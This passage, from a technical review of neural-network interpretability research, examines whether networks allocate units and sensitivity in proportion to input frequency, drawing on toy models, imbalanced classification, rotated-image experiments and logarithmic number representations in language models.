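| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two dimensions and sparse features, the feature of importance 3 gets almost six times as much capacity as the feature of importance 1. Adding a third dimension nearly triples the capacity of the feature of importance 1 but adds none to the most important feature. Under a proportional rule, every feature would have gained 50 per cent.

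The cut-offs depend on the model. Scherlis and colleagues ran simulations on the network of Elhage and colleagues, and in some of them a feature shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. That never happened in the network that computes squares.

These models had at most a few hundred features. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with 10,000, all equally important. In narrow models, some features got almost no direction, even when every feature was equally frequent. When frequencies differed, the rarest features were the most likely to be missing, and they entered last as the model got wider. This confirms the earlier picture of thresholds, but with an important revision: above a critical width, the model stores every feature. That width grows roughly as

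$$\bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where Ē is the average number of features active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active at a time, this comes to about 265, up to a constant factor. In wider models, frequency affects only how much space each feature gets. More frequent features still occupy more dimensions, but the calculation is accurate only for small differences in frequency and gives no counterpart to the allocation exponent.

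Thresholds also appear in trained language models. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo and GPT-J form linear representations of factual relations only when the subject and object occur together often enough in the training data. Either a shortage of capacity or slow learning of rare patterns would explain this.

### Rare classes that merge

A network that sorts images into classes has one weight vector per class in its last layer, and it picks the class whose vector best matches the image's activations. If the classes are equally common, long training tends to spread these vectors evenly, with the largest possible angle between every pair (about 96 degrees for ten classes). It also tends to bring the activations of all images in a class to a single point. Researchers call these two effects together neural collapse.

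When class sizes are mildly unequal, the vectors of the rare classes sit somewhat closer together. Fang and colleagues predicted that above a certain ratio between the sizes of common and rare classes, the vectors of all the rare classes would become identical, which they named minority collapse. For any given image, the network then gives all the rare classes equal probability.

The loss averages over images, so common classes dominate it. Weight decay limits the length of the vectors, and under that limit, moving the common classes further apart lowers the loss more than keeping the rare ones separate. The rare classes therefore merge once the imbalance is large enough, and a tighter limit lowers that threshold.

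Fang and colleagues then tested for the effect in two standard types of image network, VGG and ResNet, on two ten-class datasets. They kept all 5,000 or 6,000 training images for the common classes and removed images from the others. The angles between the rare classes fell to zero once the imbalance was large enough, and in the VGG network the ratio at which this happened closely matched the prediction. In another experiment, they kept each rare class at five or six images and added images to the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000, accuracy on the rare classes got worse, although their training images had not changed.

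The original proof covered only an imbalance that grows without limit. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact finite threshold in a similar model. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, proved that the same merger occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart. For a widely used contrastive loss, the merger is certain if one class makes up more than about 93 per cent of the data and the rest is split equally among the other classes.

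Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, showed that class frequency causes the effect through the weight it gives each class in the loss. They averaged the loss within each class before averaging across classes, so that a class with ten images counts as much as one with 10,000. They proved that the vectors at the minimum of this loss are evenly spaced again, whatever the class sizes. The proof concerns the training images, so it does not guarantee that a network will recognise new examples of a class with only five training images.

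Language models also choose among classes, since each possible next token is a class, and some tokens are vastly more common than others. However, these models do not reach the end point that the theory describes. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) cites measurements by Wu and Papyan in which the activations for each token converged only partly.

### Predictions that differ from proportionality

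The capacity account and the formula for cells both imply that, other things being equal, a network should devote more resources to more frequent inputs. They make different predictions about what happens when frequency, usefulness or network size changes.

| Change | Density proportional to p(s) | Capacity allocated by effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A feature becomes half as frequent | Its share roughly halves | Its share shrinks, or the feature disappears |
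| Errors on a feature become more costly, with frequency unchanged | No change | Its share grows |
| The layer becomes wider | Every feature gains by the same factor | Features with little or no capacity gain most |
| All features become sparser, with relative frequencies unchanged | No change | More features share dimensions |

The right-hand column applies most directly to separate features that are either present or absent, such as names or objects. The toy models treat features as independent or nearly so, and they do not predict how a network should divide its units along a continuous property such as angle. The formula for cells is still the more specific theory for such properties, and its prediction about sensitivity is safer than its prediction about the number of units.

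Thresholds may also be hard to see in practice. If equally common features differ in usefulness, each has its own frequency cut-off. The share of features that a network represents would then rise smoothly with their frequency, even if each feature were either stored or missing. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with both accounts. A more decisive experiment would train two networks on the same images but penalize errors on one kind of image more heavily in one of them. The formula predicts the same density in both networks, while the capacity account predicts a difference.

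## Experiments that change what an image network is trained on

If a trained network represents horizontal edges in more detail than diagonal ones, the cause could be the training photographs, the square grid of pixels, or the way the network samples that grid. Rotating every training photograph by 45 degrees separates the first explanation from the other two, because it makes diagonal edges the common ones without changing the grid or the network's design. Other experiments have changed the colours, movements or faces in the training data.

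### Rotated photographs and shifted colours

Benjamin and colleagues started with three networks already trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two of them, VGG16 and ResNet18, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The third is a vision transformer, which works largely without convolution. The researchers computed each layer's sensitivity to the angle of a patch of stripes, averaging over ten positions of the stripes within the patch.

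All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, especially in their deeper layers. Networks with random, untrained weights did not show this pattern. Shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer removed it, so the overall size of the weights could not explain it.

The researchers then retrained some of the networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity fell at vertical and horizontal and rose at the diagonals, but the networks kept some of their extra sensitivity at vertical and horizontal. This was partly because of pooling, a step that merges the outputs of neighbouring filters. In designs such as AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, the pooling windows overlap and oversample a rectangular grid, which by itself makes a network noticeably more sensitive to vertical and horizontal. Retraining the vision transformer would have taken too much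 computation, so the causal evidence comes only from convolutional networks.

Colour provides a cleaner test because a grid of pixels doesn't obviously favour any hue. Benjamin and colleagues counted the hues of all strongly coloured pixels in the ImageNet training photographs and measured how much ResNet18's activations changed with the hue of a plain coloured image. The network was more sensitive to changes around common hues. When they shifted every hue in the training photographs by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and trained a new network, the peaks in sensitivity shifted to match.

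These experiments show that the training data affect sensitivity, but each published curve comes from a single network. They also do not show how many units are tuned to each angle or hue, since sensitivity can change while that number stays the same.

### Why gradient descent learns common inputs first

The formula for cells explains uneven sensitivity as the best use of a limited number of cells and spikes. Benjamin and colleagues propose a cause that doesn't depend on such a limit. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Common inputs contribute more to the error, so the network learns them sooner. If training stops before the network has learned the rarer inputs equally well, it remains more sensitive to the common ones.

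They worked this out for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It multiplies an image x by a matrix W and tries to reproduce the same image:

$$\hat{x} = Wx$$

The perfect solution is the identity matrix, which copies every image exactly. The network can reach it because there is no noise and no layer is narrower than the image.

Each image is a sum of uncorrelated patterns called principal components. In natural photographs, the components with the largest variance are broad patches of light and dark, and those with the smallest variance are fine detail. If the weights start very small, W comes to treat each component separately, multiplying component i by a number σ_i. During training, σ_i goes from near 0, where the component is missing from the output, to 1, where the network copies it perfectly. The sensitivity of the output to the component is σ_i squared.

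For a network with N layers, σ_i grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = N\,\lambda_i\,\sigma_i^{\,2(N-1)/N}\,(1-\sigma_i)$$

Here λ_i is the variance of component i. (Benjamin and colleagues call it the standard deviation, but in their derivation it is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is a variance.) The final factor slows learning as σ_i approaches 1. With one layer and a start at zero, the solution is

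$$\sigma_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The table shows this solution for two components, one with six times the variance of the other. The last row gives the exponent a when the square root of sensitivity is proportional to variance^a. The formula for maximum information uses frequency instead of variance and predicts an exponent of 1.

| | Very start | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
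| Sensitivity to the component with variance 6 | Near 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity to the component with variance 1 | Near 0 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Ratio | 36 | 22 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| Power a | 1 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

At the start of training, the network matches the formula for maximum information. By t = 0.5 the exponent has fallen to about a half, and by t = 5 the network is almost equally sensitive to both components. Under this mechanism the exponent depends on when training stops, so it has no fixed value.

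With additional layers, the network comes much closer to learning the components one at a time. When N is 2 or more, the growth rate also depends on the current size of σ_i, so each component learns very slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If both components start at 0.001 in a two-layer network, the one with the smaller variance has reached only 0.007 by the time the other reaches 0.99. In a one-layer network that starts at zero, it would have reached 0.54 by the same point.

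A feature present in a fraction p of images has variance p(1 − p), which is almost the same as its frequency p when p is small. But a feature present in 95 per cent of images has the same variance as one present in 5 per cent, so this model would learn both at the same speed. The input distribution therefore affects learning through how unpredictable a feature is, as well as how often it occurs.

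When the network is trained to predict labels instead of copying images, σ_i approaches a target that depends on how the component relates to the labels. A component unrelated to the labels has a target of zero, so the network never learns it, however common it is. If two components have the same target, σ_i reaches it sooner for the one with more variance.

### Does the effect survive long training?

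Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, object that this kind of efficient code fades once a network has fully converged, unless something limits its capacity. The equation supports their objection for the network that copies images, but it does not establish whether the code also fades in networks that classify photographs. Training for those networks normally stops when accuracy levels off, and Benjamin and colleagues did find uneven sensitivity in them.

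Jeon and colleagues built a network that compresses each image of stripes into five numbers and rebuilds the image from them, while a second network pushes the five numbers towards a fixed, uniform distribution. They trained it on 20,000 images in which vertical and horizontal stripes were most common. The square root of Fisher information peaked at those angles, as the formula for maximum information predicts. But making the five numbers uniform is close to histogram equalisation, which maximises information in a single neuron. The design therefore builds in much of the result, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained only to do a task.

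Experiments on learning order partially support the gradient-descent account. According to the 2026 article *Representation Biases*, networks tend to represent a feature more strongly if they learn it earlier or if it is more common in the training data. Training a network on a hard feature before an easy one narrowed the gap between them but did not remove it, so learning order explains only part of why some features dominate.

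Benjamin and colleagues are also cautious about applying their mathematics to ordinary networks. With nonlinear units, nobody can say exactly which features gradient descent will learn first, and the derivation assumes small starting weights. Randomness during training might also contribute. VGG16 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, although the other two networks were not.

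### Separating frequency from information

Common inputs also tend to be useful, because a network that gets them right makes fewer errors overall. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate frequency from usefulness by training a small nonlinear network with three layers to sort images of stripes into 60 groups by angle, each 3 degrees wide. They controlled how often each angle appeared and could make an angle less informative by randomly deleting some of its labels.

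The first layer became more sensitive to the angles with more informative labels when all angles were equally frequent. It also became more sensitive to the common angles when all labels were intact and the most common angle was three times as frequent as the rarest.

In the decisive condition, the researchers deleted more labels for common angles, so that the information per example multiplied by the number of examples was the same for every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

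This shows that total label information does not fully account for the effect of frequency, but the balance was incomplete. The procedure never deleted more than half of an angle's labels, so with a threefold difference in frequency, the most common angle kept at least 1.5 times as many intact labels as the rarest. Some of the remaining preference could come from these extra labelled examples. Benjamin and colleagues still expect a large enough difference in usefulness to outweigh frequency, in line with the capacity models.

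### Counting units after rotation

Henderson and Serences ran a similar rotation experiment but also measured the tuning of individual units. They trained 12 copies of VGG-16, four each on photographs rotated by 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees. A circular mask hid the photographs' borders, which would have added straight lines. They also omitted the usual random left-right flips, which would have spoiled the 22.5-degree condition by adding edges tilted the opposite way.

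In the deep layers of the networks trained on upright photographs, units' tuning curves were most often centred near vertical and horizontal. In the other networks, the peaks moved by 22.5 or 45 degrees, matching the rotation of their training images. The most narrowly tuned units also tended to be at the common angles. Untrained networks had no surplus of units at vertical or horizontal. This is direct evidence that changing the input distribution changes both feature density and sensitivity.

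This evidence is a limited test of the formula. Henderson and Serences show the distributions as histograms and do not report how many units fell at each angle. They also left out about 30 per cent of the units in the pretrained network because their responses did not fit a bell-shaped curve. The counts also depend on the test images. With filtered photographs, the surplus of units preferring vertical and horizontal angles appeared only in the middle and deep layers. With fine stripes, many units preferred these angles even in the first layer, and the proportion changed little with depth.

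Sensitivity also followed the rotations. Untrained networks had a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal orientations in their deep layers, but in the deepest layer it was less than a fifth as large as in a trained network. The biases after training on rotated photographs were about as strong as those after training on upright ones, whereas Benjamin and colleagues found that some of the original bias remained. Network design may explain part of the difference, because VGG-16's pooling windows do not overlap.

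The location of the Fisher information peaks does not match the formula. If a network maximised information, Fisher information would be proportional to the square of p(s) and would peak exactly at the common angles. In the deep layers, it peaked about 5 degrees to either side and dipped at the common angles. Fisher information depends on the slope of the tuning curves, and a tuning curve is flat at its centre, so the many narrow curves centred on the common angles would produce this dip. Henderson and Serences suggest that the network may be better adapted to detecting common edges than to measuring their exact angle, which would suit object recognition.

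The dip is weaker evidence about density because the formula assumes smooth changes, and a sharp cluster of units at one angle breaks that assumption. The number of units could still follow p(s) while Fisher information did not.

These networks also help check the gradient-descent account. Strong peaks in Fisher information were already present after 50,000 training steps, well before accuracy levelled off. By the researchers' summary measure, the bias was generally largest at about 100,000 steps and had shrunk by 400,000. This is roughly what we would expect if the networks learn common angles first and then partly catch up on the others. Early in training, the peaks were as far as 15 degrees from the most common angles, and they later moved closer.

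*Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021) reports a similar result in fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit initially receives input from every pixel. After most connections were removed, the remaining ones tended to lie along vertical and horizontal lines. In a network trained on images rotated by 20 degrees, the lines rotated too. The pixel grid therefore cannot explain the alignment, and neither can convolution, which these networks lack. However, the paper measures where each unit's connections lie, not how many units are tuned to each angle.

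### Uneven units from evenly distributed movements

A result in *But Still It Moves* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2020) seems at first to contradict the idea that density follows the inputs. Rideaux and Welchman trained a network, MotionNet, to estimate movement in short films. They made the films by sliding small pieces of photographs in eight directions at eight speeds, with 1,000 films for every combination, so all directions were equally common. Yet more units in the network's first layer responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal movement than to diagonal movement.

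Rideaux and Welchman suspected that the edges in the photographs were the cause. When a long vertical edge moves diagonally, a small filter covering only the middle of the edge can detect only the horizontal part of the movement. Photographs with many vertical and horizontal edges therefore produce many local signals of horizontal and vertical movement, even if whole images move equally often in every direction.

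They tested this by training ten networks on each of several sets of films:

| Training films (all directions equally common) | Directions that most first-layer units preferred |
|---|---|
| Upright photographs | Up, down, left and right |
| Photographs rotated by 45 degrees | Diagonals |
| Round dots | No preference |
| Dots stretched vertically or horizontally | Up, down, left and right |
| Dots stretched diagonally | Diagonals |

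The networks in the round-dot experiment used the same pixel grid and the same design, so neither was enough to produce uneven density. Across these experiments, the evidence that architecture affects sensitivity is stronger than the evidence that it affects how many units are tuned to each value.

MotionNet does not refute the formula, but it shows how easy it is to apply the formula to the wrong distribution. The formula applies to the distribution that reaches the units, which here depends on the edges in the images as well as on how they move. A researcher who took p(s) from the labels instead would predict equal numbers of units for every direction.

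The network's output layer shows unusually clearly that sensitivity can vary while density stays the same. The layer has 64 units, one for each combination of direction and speed, so every direction has the same number of units. But the units for vertical and horizontal movement had narrower tuning, and the network could detect smaller changes around those directions. Inferring density from sensitivity would have wrongly suggested that these directions had more units.

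MotionNet underestimated the speed of faint patterns, as people do, even though it had been trained on all speeds equally often. A common explanation for this bias is that slow movement is more frequent in the world. To test this, Rideaux and Welchman trained new networks with either twice as many slow films as fast ones or the reverse, and both kinds still underestimated the speed of faint patterns. The bias reversed only when they reversed the natural relationship between speed and contrast in the films. The experiment measured errors of judgement, not the density of learned features, but it gives a reason not to attribute every bias to the frequency of the property being judged.

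### Faces and newer image networks

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, studied VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise people. Of the people in its training set whose images were still available, 1,984 were white, 211 were black and 52 were Asian. The network's activations for white faces were more widely spread than those for black or Asian faces, and it identified white people more accurately than Asian people.

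When Tian and colleagues retrained the network only on white faces, it identified new white faces better than new Asian ones. Training only on Asian faces reversed this, and training on an equal mixture removed the difference. The training data therefore caused the difference in accuracy. There is weaker evidence that it affects the spread of activations, because they analysed spread only in the original network. Asian faces were more widely spread than black faces in that network, although its dataset contained four times as many black people as Asian people, so frequency cannot be the only influence on spread. Spread also does not measure how many units respond to each group.

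In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers trained in five ways, including matching images to text and filling in hidden parts of images. They looked for tuning to angle in the models' activations and in the latents of sparse autoencoders. The training method affected this tuning more than the data or the architecture did. The datasets they compared were all collections of web images, in which vertical and horizontal edges are presumably common, so this result does not contradict the rotation experiments.

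Their main measures are the share of units tuned to any angle and the average sharpness of that tuning, so they do not show which angles have more units. In the formula, a larger population always has narrower tuning curves. But DINOv3, a recent model, had more latents tuned to angle than its predecessor DINOv2, and their tuning was broader, so the number of latents and the sharpness of their tuning can vary independently in trained networks.

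### What the experiments can say about the exponent

Two of these projects measured how feature density changes when the training images change, and the others provide evidence only on sensitivity or related quantities.

| Experiment | What changed in training | Sensitivity or accuracy | Number of units per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Edge angles, hues, labels | Followed the inputs, only partly for angles | Not measured |
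| Henderson and Serences | Edge angles | Followed the inputs, with dips at the most common angles | Followed the inputs |
| Rideaux and Welchman | Edge angles, with directions equally common | Highest for vertical and horizontal movement after training on upright images | Followed the edges |
| Tian and colleagues | Mixture of faces | Accuracy followed the mixture | Not measured |

None of these experiments estimates the allocation exponent. Rotating the photographs moves the peaks of p(s) without changing their height, so every exponent above zero predicts the same shift. To measure the exponent, researchers would have to vary the relative frequency of the common angles. If an angle went from twice to four times as frequent as the others, the ratio of units at that angle to units at each other angle would rise from 2 to 4 with an exponent of 1, and from about 1.4 to 2 with an exponent of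 1/2.

Henderson and Serences measured both the angles in the training images and the tuning of the units, but comparing their published histograms would tend to overestimate the exponent. Each filter they used to measure the images responded to a range of angles about 19 degrees wide. Such filters blur sharp peaks and make the input distribution look flatter than it is, while the peaks in the number of units remain narrow.

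The small network that Benjamin and colleagues trained to classify stripes avoids this problem because they chose p(s) themselves. For a threefold difference in frequency, the maximum-information formula predicts a ninefold difference in sensitivity, while the minimum-squared-error formula predicts a difference of only about 1.7 times. They plotted sensitivity throughout training but did not estimate the power relating it to frequency. Even a good fit would describe only one moment in training, and conclusions about density would also require a count of tuned units.

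## How language models space out numbers and other quantities

Numbers are a good test of the formula in language models. The distance between two numbers is exact, and anyone can count how often each one appears in text. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, extracted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 from 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as a power law:

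$$p(n) \propto n^{-0.77}$$

By this rule, 10 is about six times as common as 100. If the power were exactly −1, the formula for maximum information would place the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A language model doesn't need to conserve nerve impulses, so a logarithmic scale inside one would suggest that the statistics of text can produce this code without that biological constraint.

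### Logarithmic spacing in every layer tested

Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences and ran them through two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each number, Cacioli averaged the activations over the sentences, then measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. The study compared three rules for these distances:

- **Linear:** distance grows with the difference between the two numbers.
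- **Logarithmic:** distance grows with the difference between their logarithms.
- **Power law:** distance grows with the difference between n₁^β and n₂^β, where the fit chooses β. A β of 1 is linear, and a β close to 0 is practically logarithmic.

The study did the same with 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The logarithmic rule fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and the upper 16 layers of each model. In the layers of Llama where the pattern for numbers was clearest, the logarithmic rule accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the linear rule. For durations, the power law fitted better than the logarithmic rule in 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 of the 16 in Mistral.

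The 96 results are not independent, because each layer adds to the activations of the layer before it. But the logarithm also fitted better than the linear rule in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, although the fit was looser. It also fitted better in the version of Llama without instruction training, which means that the spacing arises while the model learns to predict text.

Cacioli also tested 26 nouns about as frequent as the numbers. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with frequency. This makes it unlikely that the number line is just a side effect of common words having different activations from rare ones. The nouns do not test the spacing formula, though, because they have no natural order.

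### Where the predictions failed

Cacioli registered the hypotheses before collecting data, and several of them failed.

One hypothesis was that precision would fall as values grow. It held for numbers in Llama and for durations in both main models, but failed for lengths and for numbers in Mistral and Qwen. The failure is hard to interpret because Cacioli defined precision as 1 divided by the distance in activation space between neighbouring test values. Values that are farther apart in that space are easier to distinguish, so this measure is lowest where the model separates them best. If the model spaced numbers logarithmically, the measure would rise from one whole number to the next, the opposite of the prediction. The test values were also unevenly spaced, with jumps such as 700 to 1,000, which alone could produce a downward trend.

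Cacioli tested this more directly by asking the models which of two expressions was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy depended on the ratio between the numbers, as Weber's law predicts. It could reliably detect a difference of about 20 per cent, similar to people, although the confidence interval runs from 4 to 36 per cent. Qwen's accuracy also depended on the ratio, but Mistral's depended more on the absolute difference, even though its number line was equally logarithmic.

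When comparing durations and lengths, Llama and Mistral were right about half the time, which is chance. The questions mixed units, so a model might have to compare a year with 200 days. Activations for equal quantities in different units were less similar than activations for different quantities in the same unit. The models may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

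The last failure is that the models don't necessarily use the number line where it is clearest. Cacioli found a direction in activation space that tracked the logarithm of the number, pushed the activations along it, and measured how much the model's answers changed. In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is weak, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In layer 23, where the pattern is clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of a random one in an early layer and 2.3 times in a late layer.

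A weak effect in late layers does not prove that the model doesn't use the number line, because it may have already used the number in earlier layers. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found a pattern like this in Mistral-7B when it added two numbers. Replacing activations at the number itself in layers before about 14 changed the sum. After about layer 20, only replacing activations at the final token of the question changed it.

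### Checking the exponent

A logarithm could beat a straight line even if the formula were wrong about the amount of compression. If density is proportional to p(n), a number's position on the line is the running total of the density:

$$x(n) \propto \int_1^n t^{-0.77}\,dt \propto n^{0.23} - 1$$

The formula therefore predicts a β of 0.23, but Cacioli's fits gave about 0.01. The table shows how much of the line from 1 to 1,000 each range would occupy.

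| Range | Even spacing | Formula (β = 0.23) | Cacioli's fit (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 to 100 | 9% | 30% | 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90% | 52% | 34% |

The models compress large numbers more than the formula predicts. The density rule would produce this result only if its allocation exponent were about 1.3 instead of 1. An allocation that minimises squared error fits even less well, because its exponent is 1/2.

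Cacioli argues that the formula gives roughly logarithmic compression whenever frequency falls as a power law with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. That range is too wide, because at 0.5 the formula gives a square-root scale, on which the numbers from 1 to 10 occupy only 7 per cent of the line. Cacioli acknowledges that the compression is unusually strong, and suggests that the cause may be the lack of biological limits or the need to fit numbers into a space shared with everything else the model represents.

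The comparison also assumes that the straight-line distance between two activations equals the distance along the number line. If the line curves through activation space, the straight-line distance is shorter, usually by more for points that are further apart. The formula makes the gap between 100 and 1,000 nearly three times as long as the gap between 1 and 10. Curvature would shorten the longer gap more, making the two gaps look closer in length and the spacing look more logarithmic than it is. The comparison further assumes that later layers can read equal distances equally well everywhere on the line.

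The value of 0.01 is doubtful. Cacioli reports it for all three instruction-trained models, although they fit the logarithmic rule to different degrees. This agreement could mean that the fitting procedure stopped at a lower limit.

An earlier study shows how much the answer depends on the method. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) projects activations for numbers onto a single line and measures the ratio of each gap between successive powers of ten to the gap before it. The ratio is 1 if the scale is logarithmic and 10 if it is linear. The formula predicts a ratio of about 1.7 if the power law for 1 to 1,000 also holds for larger numbers.

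They chose the line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that best tracks those values.

| Model | Gap ratio, PCA | Gap ratio, PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
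| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Every model compresses numbers more than the formula predicts when measured with PCA, but every model except GPT-2 compresses them less than predicted when measured with PLS. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS stretches the line to fit its target. But PCA can pick up other properties that vary with a number's size, such as how many tokens it takes up. In Pythia and Mistral, random strings of letters lined up by length almost as well as numbers did by value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were only loosely in order along the PCA line, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

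### Units that rise and units that peak

All these distances describe whole layers. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked at individual units in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues began with a derivation for a model that stores each number n as a single coordinate between 0 and 1, which later layers read with the same amount of noise everywhere. If training rewards the model for telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur, the slope of the best coordinate at n is proportional to p(n), the probability of n. The coordinate is then the cumulative distribution, as in the fly's eye, and it always rises with n. They note that a response that peaks in the middle would be suboptimal for such a model, but that the argument concerns one idealised coordinate and does not determine how individual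 units should respond.

They then gave the models sentences containing the numbers 1 to 40 and recorded the units' responses. Every model had units that tracked the number closely. The researchers picked the units whose responses had the strongest linear correlation with the number, and all of those responses rose or fell steadily as the number increased. This selection guarantees the result, because a unit that peaks at 20 has little linear correlation with the number and would not be picked.

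When they instead picked the 30 units that a quadratic curve fitted best, the share with bell-shaped responses ranged from none in several Qwen models to 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. Every model had some units with bell-shaped responses among its full set of well-tuned units. Many of these units in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they were not merely detecting particular digits. The evidence for this was weaker in most Qwen models.

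Each bell-shaped unit responds most strongly to one number, so one could count the units that peak at each number and compare the counts with p(n). Wu and colleagues did not do this, and their selection rule would bias the counts because it accepts only units that peak between 5 and 36. If density followed the power law, about 37 per cent of the units for 1 to 40 would peak at a number from 1 to 4, and the rule would exclude them all.

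### Other accounts of the number code

Some researchers describe language models as representing numbers in ways other than along a logarithmic line. Their findings matter here because a different representation could be as precise for rare numbers as for common ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and found that the probes tracked the numbers' values well. This does not imply that the model spaces numbers evenly. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can succeed on a smooth logarithmic curve because the curve is nearly straight over short stretches. A simpler reason is that the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, so "linear" describes how they read the activations. The probes were also imprecise. In every layer, fewer than half of their estimates were within 1 per cent of the true value.

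In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, its errors are mostly multiples of 10 or 100. A model that represented numbers on a blurry number line would more often miss by 1 or 2. They trained probes that place each digit on a circle, with 9 next to 0. These probes recovered every digit correctly for about 91 per cent of the numbers tested, while a probe that used a single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

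They also edited the activations to change one digit by 5. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and came close in about half. Editing along a linear direction for the number's value worked less than 1 per cent of the time.

Cacioli replies that the logarithm of the number accounts for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, and digit count for only 8 to 15 per cent. But digit count doesn't capture which digits a number contains, which is what Levy and Geva's circles represent. Those circles would be hard to detect with Cacioli's 26 numbers, since only 15 and 150 have more than one nonzero digit.

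*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes number embeddings as sums of sine waves with different periods. A probe that assumes this structure recovered the numbers almost perfectly in several models, though OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to numbers in ordinary text, and in most tests the probes identified the exact number more than 90 per cent of the time.

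Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the three rules for distance fitted badly, and they never did. But a good fit to these 26 numbers is weak evidence against waves. Apart from 15, every test value from 10 upwards is a multiple of 10, and a wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value at all of those multiples.

These codes can coexist with a logarithmic line, and Levy and Geva say that models may hold several representations of a number at once. A pure sine and cosine pair is equally sensitive to changes at every value, like the two-unit layer for edge angles described earlier. A model could use waves or digit circles for exact values and a compressed line for approximate size. In that case, the spacing of numbers along the line would not determine how precisely the model represents rare numbers.

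### Frequency or the company that numbers keep

Cacioli's evidence is correlational because the study did not change how often numbers appeared in any training data. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates frequency from context experimentally, but it studies waves instead of logarithmic spacing.

They found that the frequencies of numbers in text have a repeating pattern, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same periods appear in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. They then trained models with about 300 million parameters on altered text. In one version, they replaced every number with another drawn at random according to its overall frequency. This kept each number as common as before but removed its relationship to the words and numbers around it.

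The embeddings kept their periodic pattern, but a linear probe predicted a number's last digit no better than chance. After training on ordinary text, the same kind of model scored about 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Frequency alone produced the periodic pattern, but the models needed context to learn a structure that a linear probe could use. Training on the same altered text could show whether logarithmic spacing also depends on context.

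There is a theoretical reason to expect that the statistics of text might shape how models arrange such quantities. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this regularity is enough to arrange the months in a circle in word-embedding models, and the predicted shapes match those in large language models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the proof to other regularities, including one that places stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

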